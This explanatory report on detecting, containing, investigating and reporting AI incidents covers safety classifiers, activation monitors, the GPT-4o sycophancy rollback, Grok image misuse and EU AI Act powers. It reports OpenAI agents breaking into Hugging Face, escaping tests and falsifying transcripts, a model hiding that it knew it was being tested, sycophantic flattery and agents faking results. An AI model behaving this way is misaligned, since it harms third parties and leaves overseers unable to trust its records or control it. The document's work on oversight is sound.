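Dangerous uses of a popular system are rare, so even a good filter will mostly flag harmless conversations. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A fast filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations is dangerous.

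In general, if a share *r* of conversations is dangerous, and the filter catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are real is

*rc* / [*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*].

Here *r* is 0.00001, *c* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.001, so about 0.94% of alarms are real. Improving the catch rate hardly helps, because even a filter that caught all 100 dangerous conversations would raise 10,000 false alarms. To make half the alarms real, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 100,000.

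It could instead add a slower, more careful check of only the conversations the fast filter flagged. If this check confirms 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain for people to review. At ten minutes each, reviewing all of the fast filter's alarms would have taken about 210 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing the remaining 190 takes four people. However, the system as a whole now misses ten dangerous conversations a day instead of five.

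This calculation assumes that the slow check doesn't make the same mistakes as the fast filter. But both may wrongly flag a crime novelist's questions about poison. If the slow check wrongly confirmed 10% of the fast filter's false alarms, reviewers would receive 1,000 of them a day instead of 100. A provider should therefore test the slow check on conversations that the fast filter has already flagged, because testing it on ordinary traffic would greatly underestimate how often it confirms false alarms.

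### Matching the action to the alarm

How strong an action an alarm should trigger depends on the chance *p* that the alarm is real, the harm *H* that the action would prevent if it is, and the harm *C* that the action would do to somebody innocent if it isn't. Acting does more good than harm on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *H*/*C* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*.

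That ratio is about 105 after the fast filter alone. Blocking an answer usually passes the test, because helping someone poison a neighbour is far more than 105 times as bad as making a novelist rephrase a question. The ratio falls to about 1.1 after both checks, which makes much harsher actions reasonable.

If the provider suspended accounts based on the fast filter alone, it would wrongly suspend as many as 10,000 people a day. A user who has 1,000 harmless conversations in a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of triggering at least one, so most heavy users would eventually lose their accounts.

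A sensible design blocks a request on weak evidence but suspends an account only on strong evidence. The harm from mistakes is hard to weigh when setting these thresholds, because there is no agreed measure of how much wrongly refusing a medical question harms the person who asked it. A provider may also block too much, because it loses more from a public scandal than from thousands of unexplained refusals.

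### What safety classifiers achieve

Published figures are in the same range as those in this invented example. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers, models trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers, against 10,000 simulated attempts to extract dangerous information from Claude. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

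For a service with 10 million conversations a day, 0.38% would mean 38,000 extra refusals. In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor that uses a cascade like the one above. A classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 5,000 conversations at the same volume, and used one-fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

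False refusals and costs have fallen quickly. The catch rate is harder to interpret, because Anthropic generated the 10,000 attempts itself, and real attackers adapt to whatever blocks them. The classifiers also focus on a few subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a provider can describe fairly well what it wants to block. A 95% catch rate on those subjects is weak evidence of how well a filter would recognise, say, advice that encourages an eating disorder.

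Classifiers are trained on labelled examples, which may not exist yet for a new kind of harm. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons inside language models as detectors, which takes no extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Such a detector might be useful in the first hours of an incident, while engineers collect the examples to train a better one.

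### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Most monitors read a model's answers and written reasoning. This works only as long as the writing reflects what the model is doing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement Anthropic published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) warns that the writing may do so less and less, because more capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

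Models can also tamper with the written record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the research organisation METR examined transcripts from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of them. All the changes METR found were small, but it could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

For these reasons, Lindsey argues that monitors which read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, have become more urgent. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Running one takes little extra computation because the model already produces the activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a cascade of checks on the company's internal use of its models. It starts with probes, continues with a reviewing model and automated investigation,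 and ends with people.

A probe gives only a score for whatever its designers trained it to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates a model's activations into sentences. Two copies of the model are trained together. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description contains about them. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

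This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a fluent description may still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. This is practical in an audit that lasts days, but less so for a monitor that must return a decision within seconds. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

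The difficulty extends beyond internal monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. This is another reason to let a monitor of uncertain reliability trigger a second check, but to require more evidence before cutting off anyone's access.

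### The value of speed

If a fault produces harmful outputs at a steady rate, the number of them equals the rate multiplied by the time the provider takes to contain the fault. At 40 an hour, a provider that contains the fault in 30 minutes allows 20 harmful outputs, and one that takes three days allows 2,880.

The time to containment is the time taken to notice a fault, decide what to do and act, so saving an hour at any stage shortens the total by an hour. A provider that takes two days to notice a fault gains little from a switch that works in one second instead of ten minutes.

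An incomplete measure taken early can be better than a complete one taken late. Suppose an AI system produces 40 harmful outputs an hour. The provider has a crude filter ready after 30 minutes that stops 80% of them, and a full repair after three days. If the provider uses the filter, 20 harmful outputs get through before it starts and about 570 more before the repair. The total is about 590, compared with 2,880 if the provider waits for the repair.

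The Hugging Face breach suggests how much warning a working monitor can give. In a report on the breach that Henry quotes, OpenAI states that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have detected the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgement about its own system after it knew what to look for. A day is ample time to shut down a test, but an alert helps only if the staff who receive it understand it and act.

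### OpenAI withdraws an update, April 2025

In spring 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It then monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended.

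Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, as a quick but incomplete fix. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The first mitigation came roughly three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete after about five. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

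OpenAI moved quickly once it had decided to act. Most of the delay came earlier, because the signals it relied on could not show the fault. Before the release, its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

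Flattery is hard to monitor because people tend to enjoy it. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals for training the update, and it believes they probably strengthened the model's tendency to agree. User ratings could have risen even as the product got worse.

OpenAI announced corrective action afterwards. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the evidence rested on judgement rather than measurement.

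### X restricts Grok's image tool, January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could edit photographs that people had posted on the social network X. From late December 2025, users had it produce sexualised versions of photographs of women, and in some cases of children, without their consent. The misuse was easy to detect because both the images and the victims' complaints appeared publicly on X.

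On 9 January 2026, X limited the image tool on its site to paying subscribers. Over the following weekend, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account on the site would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

The two measures belong to different rows of the table. Limiting the tool to subscribers restricted its use, so fewer people could abuse it and those who still could were easier to identify. But the harmful function still worked for anyone willing to pay, and knowing that the culprit was a subscriber did little to help a woman whose picture had been altered. The 14 January measure switched off the part of the function that caused the harm.

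Better detection would have helped OpenAI in April 2025 far more than it would have helped X. X needed somebody with the authority to switch off a popular feature, and a rule for when to do it. The governments of Indonesia and Malaysia could only block Grok entirely. This kept people there from seeing or making the images, but it also blocked every legitimate use, and it could not stop a user in another country from altering a photograph of an Indonesian woman.

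### Legal powers to stop a system

The EU AI Act gives several parties the power to stop a high-risk system, and the provider has to build the means of stopping it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

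A system's safe state depends on its job. A robot arm may be safe when it stops moving. With the emergency-call tool, a blank screen would be dangerous. Its safe state would still show dispatchers every waiting call, with its time and location, so that they could rank the calls themselves.

Article 14 also requires the provider to help overseers stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers who assume the software is right may not press the stop button when they should.

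The provider must also correct faults. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements to immediately bring the system into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, whichever is appropriate. Withdrawal stops new copies from reaching customers, while recalling or disabling the system also deals with the copies they already have. The provider must tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

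Deployers must act on risk even when they cannot tell whether the system breaks any rule. Under Article 26, as the European Commission reproduces it, a deployer that has reason to think using the system as instructed may present such a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This should settle, for example, whether a night supervisor may overrule the software.

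Article 26's duty to suspend could cause problems in two ways. It refers to use in accordance with the instructions, so it doesn't clearly apply if a short-staffed centre ignores them and lets the ranking decide which callers hear a recorded message. The centre should still stop the practice, because it has a separate duty to follow the instructions. The duty to suspend also has no exception for cases in which suspending the system would do more harm than leaving it on.

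The EU postponed these articles, so they will not bind the emergency-call tool's provider or its customers until December 2027 at the earliest.

Authorities can order a company to act when it hasn't done so itself, but this takes longer. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can give its operator up to 15 working days, or three weeks, to correct, withdraw or recall it. At 40 harmful outputs an hour, the system would produce about another 20,000 in the three weeks after the order.

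The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises, under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026. It can order corrective measures and enforce them with penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. But it must send the company its preliminary findings before formally finding a breach, and notify the relevant national authority before restricting or withdrawing a system in that country. If a national authority asks it to look into a case, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

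These safeguards are reasonable, since a wrong order could ruin a company or take away a service that people need. They also mean that public authorities will seldom stop a harm in its first hours. The law speeds up mitigation mainly by requiring providers and deployers to prepare a way to stop a system before anything goes wrong.

### The ban on intimate images

One of the Act's newest rules makes a product's legality depend partly on how its provider responds to abuse. Since 2 December 2026, the amendments have prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

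The ban applies to every system designed to produce such material. It also applies to a system designed for other purposes if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and "correct observed or reported misuse". A provider that released a system with a good filter could therefore still break the law later if it ignored complaints that the filter was failing.

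Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. A design studio that edits ordinary product photographs with a poorly protected tool does not break it, though the tool's provider may.

The recitals list safeguards that could count as adequate measures. Several work while the system is running, including filters on requests and outputs, limits on use, detection of abuse, and a way for people to report an image and have the provider act on it. A provider's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that the system will produce it.

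The word "sufficiently" is vague. If users of a large service made 10,000 attempts a day to create such images, a filter that stopped 95% would let through 500. That might be the best performance available, but few people would call it reliable prevention. The amendments also set no deadline for correcting misuse. A court would probably judge a delay by what the provider could have done in that time, and after the events of January 2026 a provider could hardly claim that switching off one function takes weeks. Limiting such a tool to paying customers would be a weak defence, because it does nothing for the people in the images that subscribers continue to make.

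The duty to respond to reported misuse also gives affected people a role they mostly lack elsewhere in the Act. A person's complaint becomes evidence that the provider knew of the misuse, and whether and how the provider responds is relevant to whether the product was lawful.

### Harms that leave nothing to block

All seven actions depend on somebody being able to identify what has to stop. The hiring tool's discrimination shows only across many applicants, so a filter that examines each output as it appears cannot detect it. Once somebody has tallied enough decisions to reveal the pattern, the employer can only switch off the ranking or have people review all the applications.

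Chatbots can also cause harm slowly. For example, a lonely user might talk to one every evening for months and gradually stop seeing friends, even if each reply is kind and unobjectionable. The provider could limit the length of conversations or suggest a break, but it would be acting on a guess about the user's life. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and must then rely entirely on reports from the people affected. A user in this situation may not recognise the harm, and so may not report it.

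### Models that people have downloaded

A provider cannot block or roll back copies of a model that people run on their own computers. It can publish a repaired version, warn users and ask websites to stop distributing the old one, but users do not have to switch to the new one.

Suppose the copies of a downloaded model together produce 40 harmful outputs an hour, and half of the remaining users move to the repaired version every 30 days. After the repair, the old copies will produce about 41,500 more harmful outputs (28,800/ln 2) before they disappear. This estimate is optimistic because the people who want the harmful outputs are the least likely to update.

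The law makes some allowance for this. The recital on intimate images says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases. That is fair to a developer who cannot recall a released model. It also means that the most important safeguards for such models are those the developer builds in before release.

### When stopping does harm

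People come to rely on a service, and switching it off can hurt them. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. If a filter cuts off a conversation with someone in distress, the provider should at least end it by showing them a way to reach a person.

Switching off a faulty tool can do more harm than leaving it on. Suppose the emergency-call tool handles 20,000 calls a day, of which 400 are life-threatening. It used to put 90% of those 400 in its top category and miss 40 a day. A faulty update lowers the rate to 84%, so it now misses 64. If dispatchers working without the tool would recognise only 80% of these calls, they would miss 80 a day, 16 more than the faulty tool does.

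Returning to the earlier version would bring the figure back to 40, if the provider can do it quickly. If it can't, the centres might leave the tool on and have people listen to the calls it is known to misjudge. But if dispatchers would recognise 88% of the life-threatening calls without the tool, they would miss 48, and switching it off would be right. The decision depends on how well staff perform without the tool, which a centre cannot measure during an incident.

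The centres therefore need to prepare and test a manual fallback for the tool. Dispatchers need a fixed set of questions for ranking calls by hand, and a list of waiting callers that stays available when the provider's servers are down. They also need practice, because people who have followed the tool's ranking for two years will be slow without it. Each centre could run one shift a month without the tool, with extra staff on duty, and later compare the dispatchers' rankings with what the hospitals found. After a year, it would have a rough measure of how well its dispatchers rank calls by hand, and the night-shift supervisor would know whether switching the tool off was likely to lead to fewer deaths or more.

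## Investigating an incident and encouraging candid reports

Switching off a faulty tool protects future callers, but it does not explain what went wrong. Suppose a stroke patient dies after the emergency-call tool puts her near the bottom of the list. An investigation must establish what the tool did with her call, why it did so, who could have prevented the death, and what the provider and the dispatch centre will change. With good logs, investigators can establish within hours what the tool did. Finding out why may take weeks of experiments, and deciding who could have prevented the death requires judgement about what staff can reasonably do on a busy night.

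There are few established methods for investigating and analyzing AI incidents, and Wei and Heim describe the practice as immature. NIST still listed evidence collection as an area for future work in November 2026, nearly six months after a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants.

### What to preserve

To reproduce a ranking, investigators need the version of the model that handled the call, its settings and standing instructions, and any outside data it used, such as a list of available ambulances. They also need a record of the dispatcher's screen and the staff rota, or they can explain only the software's part in the incident. If the provider built the tool on another company's model, it cannot save that model itself, so its contract should require that company to keep each version for a fixed time after replacing it.

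The evidence has to survive until somebody notices the incident. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about the incident in early October. A company that deleted its test logs after 30 days would have had little left to examine. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been long enough, but it covers high-risk systems rather than laboratory tests, and it does not apply yet.

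Logs also need protection from the systems they describe, since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. A common technique is to chain the entries. The software computes a short fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Investigators can detect the alteration if somebody has stored a recent fingerprint on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

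NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in October 2026, one of which is evidence. According to Hoefer's summary of the practices, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report that reviews the incident and the response to it. They should also strengthen their controls before restarting the agents.

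Another recommended practice could destroy evidence. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that a company discards after one task. This makes it harder for agents to leave messages for one another, but it also deletes any data on the machine that nobody has copied.

### Rebuilding the sequence of events

Suppose the patient rang at 2.10 a.m. and the tool ranked her call low within seconds. At 2.14 an ambulance became free, and the dispatcher sent it to a caller higher on the list. At 2.30 the patient's husband rang again, and this time the dispatcher recognised a stroke. The next ambulance left at 2.34, 20 minutes after the one she could have had.

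These times come from the phone system, the tool's server and the ambulance's tracker, whose clocks may not match. If the tracker's clock was five minutes fast, the first ambulance had gone to somebody else before the patient rang, and the low ranking was not the reason she didn't get it. Investigators can check by comparing the times that two of the systems recorded for the same event, such as the dispatcher's call to the crew.

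They should also ask people outside the company. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which staff reports identified new incidents most often, but reports from patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped. In this case, the husband may be the only person who knows when his wife's speech changed.

### Replaying the call

If the tool uses a language model, it can rank the same recording differently on different runs. Suppose the faulty version ranks a particular call low 5% of the time. An investigator who replays it once has a 95% chance of seeing a correct ranking, and might conclude that the tool works. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* replays is 1 − 0.95^*n*, so the investigator needs at least 59 replays for that chance to exceed 95%.

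Replays can also show whether an update was to blame. Engineers might play the stroke patient's recording 200 times to the version that ran that night and 200 times to its predecessor. If the newer version ranks the call low 60 times and the older one 4 times, the rates are 30% and 2%. The share of the newer version's low rankings that would not have occurred with the older version is then at least

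(0.30 − 0.02) / 0.30 ≈ 93%.

With 200 runs, the 30% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, but the update very probably caused the ranking.

The engineers can then change one part of the input at a time. If the tool ranks the call correctly when an actor reads the same words clearly, the slurred speech probably caused the error, rather than the symptoms the caller described.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its later steps depend on websites and other agents that may have changed since. Investigators would therefore have to build a copy of the agent's environment, and the model may recognise the copy as a test and behave differently.

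### Separating the tool from the people around it

The low ranking may not be the only cause of the delay. Suppose the provider had instructed dispatchers to listen to every low-ranked call within three minutes, but the centre had one dispatcher on duty instead of the usual two. The patient would have had the 2.14 ambulance if the ranking had been accurate. If a second dispatcher had been on duty, someone would probably have heard her slurred speech by 2.13 and sent the same ambulance.

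Either change alone would probably have prevented the delay, so it makes little sense to say that the software was 60% responsible and the staffing 40%. Investigators should list each cause whose removal would have changed the outcome and say who controlled it. The provider controlled the update, and the centre controlled the rota.

Investigators should be slow to blame the dispatcher. If the logs show that dispatchers at all five centres skipped most of these checks, the instruction was probably unrealistic, and disciplining one person would not fix the problem. The provider would do more good by making the check easier, for example by playing the first few seconds of each low-ranked call automatically. Someone should then measure whether dispatchers make more checks, since an after-action report can recommend a change that nobody carries out.

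### Repairing the tool without losing the evidence

The provider has good reason to repair the tool immediately, because other callers are at risk. But if its engineers overwrite the faulty version, nobody can replay the call on it.

Article 73(6) of the AI Act addresses this conflict. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect later analysis of the causes. The paragraph treats corrective action as part of the investigation, so this restriction probably covers a repair that overwrites the faulty version. The provider need not wait for the authorities' permission, however. The centres can also stop using the ranking straight away, because this doesn't alter the software.

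Saving a copy of the faulty version removes most of the conflict between investigating an incident and repairing the tool. The provider copies the version with its settings and logs, gives the authority a digital fingerprint of the copy, and repairs the live tool. Investigators can experiment on the copy for months and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed it.

Saving copies of the tool has limits. If the tool keeps learning from calls, the version available on Monday may differ from the one that ran on Saturday night, unless the provider saves copies on a schedule. A copy also cannot preserve an outside mapping service as it was that night. Storing the most capable models creates a security risk too, because a thief could use a stored model that can break into other companies' servers.

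An authority may also want evidence the provider would rather not keep. Under the amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, the AI Office can order a company it supervises to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. It can also inspect premises in the EU, copy and seal records, question staff and appoint independent experts.

A retention order cannot recover data the company has already deleted, so it works only if the AI Office learns of the incident in time. The power also applies to AI systems in use or on the market, so it may not cover an internal prototype like the one that primarily drove the breach, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

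### When the company investigates itself

A company can start investigating an incident in its own system the same day, because it has the logs and the engineers who built the system. But it also chooses which questions to investigate, and its findings could lead to court-ordered payments.

A company that investigates itself can still produce unflattering findings. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate the key findings of its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI now monitors its agents' written reasoning and tool use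 more closely.

OpenAI made these admissions after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, when silence was no longer realistic, so they are weaker evidence of what a company would write about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing for their analysis.

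The parties agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had worked together or concealed what they did. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended or whether the planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents did and much of why, but not who at OpenAI could have prevented it or whether the company's changes would stop it from happening again.

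OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The company could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators could describe the terms of the inquiry and say whether they thought an important redaction remained unexplained. One redaction they mention covers some of the context on how the main model was trained and used.

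The investigators' report became stronger because OpenAI gave them more access as the work went on. The original plan was two days at OpenAI's offices, and they began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and later gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, that it had found with a simple search for agents using the main message board. To check for gaps, the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report significantly.

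The investigators could not test the main model's behaviour with replays because they could not run the model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either. Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' temporary workspaces had been reset.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to search and summarise it. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often accepted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, though they noticed no case of it. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system read its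 confidential records.

The inquiry was much better than having only the company's account, and the investigators call it an excellent precedent. But it depended on OpenAI's invitation, and a company with more to hide could refuse to invite investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

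### An independent public investigator

In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) doesn't need a company's invitation to investigate an accident. It can compel people to produce evidence, and it publishes its findings on the probable cause. The aircraft's manufacturer and the airline usually take part because the board needs their expertise, but the board leads the investigation and excludes their lawyers and insurers.

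The NTSB cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations to those who can, including the FAA, and the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those it receives. Separating the investigator from the regulator also makes it easier to examine the regulator's own mistakes, which may have contributed to an accident. In an AI case, the NTSB's counterpart could ask why an authority had ignored earlier complaints about the emergency-call tool.

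Neither the EU nor the United States has such a body for AI. The AI Office can compel evidence from the companies it supervises, but it can also fine them, so an engineer who answers its questions frankly may help build a case against her employer. The Office must publish the main content of its enforcement decisions, but these decisions concern whether a company complied with the law and may not explain the technical cause of an incident. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent external investigation.

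A small public body might be able to handle these investigations. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. If investigating each one took as much effort as the Hugging Face inquiry, the same three people would need 264 working days, or a little over a year. Most incidents would be simpler, but an inquiry that also covered safeguards and training would take longer. It may be harder to hire people who understand the most advanced models and do not work for the companies that make them.

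### Why candour is costly

Most investigations begin when somebody admits that something went wrong. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers could use those facts to prevent a similar failure, but a plaintiff could use them to show that the company knew of the danger and did nothing.

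Suppose that reporting a near miss would cost the emergency-call provider €2 million in legal expenses and lost sales, and that being caught hiding it would cost €10 million. If the provider cares only about money, it will report when the chance of being caught is above 20% (€2 million divided by €10 million). An authority can therefore encourage reporting by lowering the cost of reporting, raising the cost of being caught or making it more likely that hidden incidents are discovered.

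A fine alone may be too small to persuade a company to report an incident. California's maximum for a large frontier developer is $1 million per violation. If reporting would cost the company $2 million, it would lose less by staying silent and paying the fine, even if discovery were certain. The company would need some other reason to report, such as its reputation or its staff's conscience.

### Confidential reports and safe harbours

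Aviation reduces the personal risk of reporting honestly. NASA runs a confidential system for people such as pilots and mechanics, and it removes details that could identify the reporter before analysts share the lessons. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Wei and Heim count at least eight other voluntary programmes, run by the FAA for particular groups such as dispatchers, flight attendants and air traffic controllers.

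Reports about frontier AI would be much harder to anonymise than reports from a dispatcher at one of many centres. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, so a report about an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills might identify its developer even without a name.

A safe harbour can protect someone whose identity is known. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. The penalties are essential because a company could otherwise claim protection with a report that left out the worst facts. IAPS suggests that auditors approved by the regulator could help detect such omissions.

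A narrow safe harbour might prevent an authority from using an incident report as evidence of a violation, while a broad one might also block lawsuits over the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology favours no blanket safe harbour, and relies on liability for severe harms to support a framework that otherwise has limited binding force. Protecting reports is compatible with this approach if the protection covers only the act of reporting and the company remains liable for the harm.

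Existing AI rules offer little protection of this kind. Under the AI Act, authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company itself notified them of the infringement, but they don't have to reduce the fine if it did. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so competitors and journalists can't obtain them that way, but the exemption doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own records.

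### Protecting people who speak up

Whistleblower protection works mainly by making discovery more likely. In the example above, a provider that put its chance of being caught at 5% would stay silent. If it thought one of its engineers could safely go to the authority, it might raise that estimate to 30%, and reporting would become the cheaper choice even if no engineer ever went to the authority.

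SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, without retaliation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. These provisions would not cover an engineer at the emergency-call company unless it also trained frontier models.

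The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. This covers many more companies, but a near miss is not necessarily an infringement. An engineer may have to decide whether to risk her job by reporting one before lawyers have worked out whether her employer broke a rule, and therefore whether the law protects her.

People outside the company have less to fear from it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a separate category, citizen reporting, for incident reports from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations, and emphasises reports to an independent external body. Its survey of efforts to collect AI incidents found only two organisations that actively took such reports. SB 53 now gives members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents, though they will rarely see one from outside.

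### What secrecy takes from victims

The main objection to confidential reporting is that it can leave the people who suffered without the facts. The stroke patient's husband may not know that software ranked his wife's call. If the provider tells the authority in confidence, both learn something useful, but he loses his best chance of finding out whether anyone was at fault. The public also needs to know how often such tools fail to judge whether dispatch centres should buy them.

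Openness can also help safety. OpenAI said it learned of the Hugging Face breach from the victim's public disclosure. If Hugging Face had instead reported the breach confidentially to an agency that did not pass the report on, OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise the agents as its own.

Aviation partly resolves the conflict by treating close calls differently from accidents. A pilot can report a near miss in confidence, but after a crash the NTSB investigates and publishes its findings. Federal law bars the use of the board's accident report in lawsuits for damages, but its investigators' factual findings can still be used in court, so families get the facts and the board can discuss causes without deciding who pays damages.

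A similar division would suit the emergency-call tool. Dispatchers could report, without fear of punishment, calls they caught the tool ranking too low, and the provider could receive only totals and anonymised descriptions. After a death or serious injury, the centre would tell the family that software had ranked the call, and an investigator would publish the sequence of events. The provider could keep its source code confidential, and the published account could omit personal details. Investigators of AI incidents would also be justified in withholding some facts, such as how an agent broke into a server, but only until the owner has repaired the server.

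### Choosing a reporting system

Wei and Heim's framework, published in November 2025, breaks the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The first is the system's goal, which can be learning or accountability. The table shows what the other six choices might be under each goal in a scheme for emergency-call tools.

| Choice | If the goal is learning | If the goal is accountability |
|---|---|---|
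| Who reports, and to whom | Dispatchers and engineers, to a body that cannot fine anyone | The provider, victims and the public, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Mainly safety failures | Safety failures and violations of rights |
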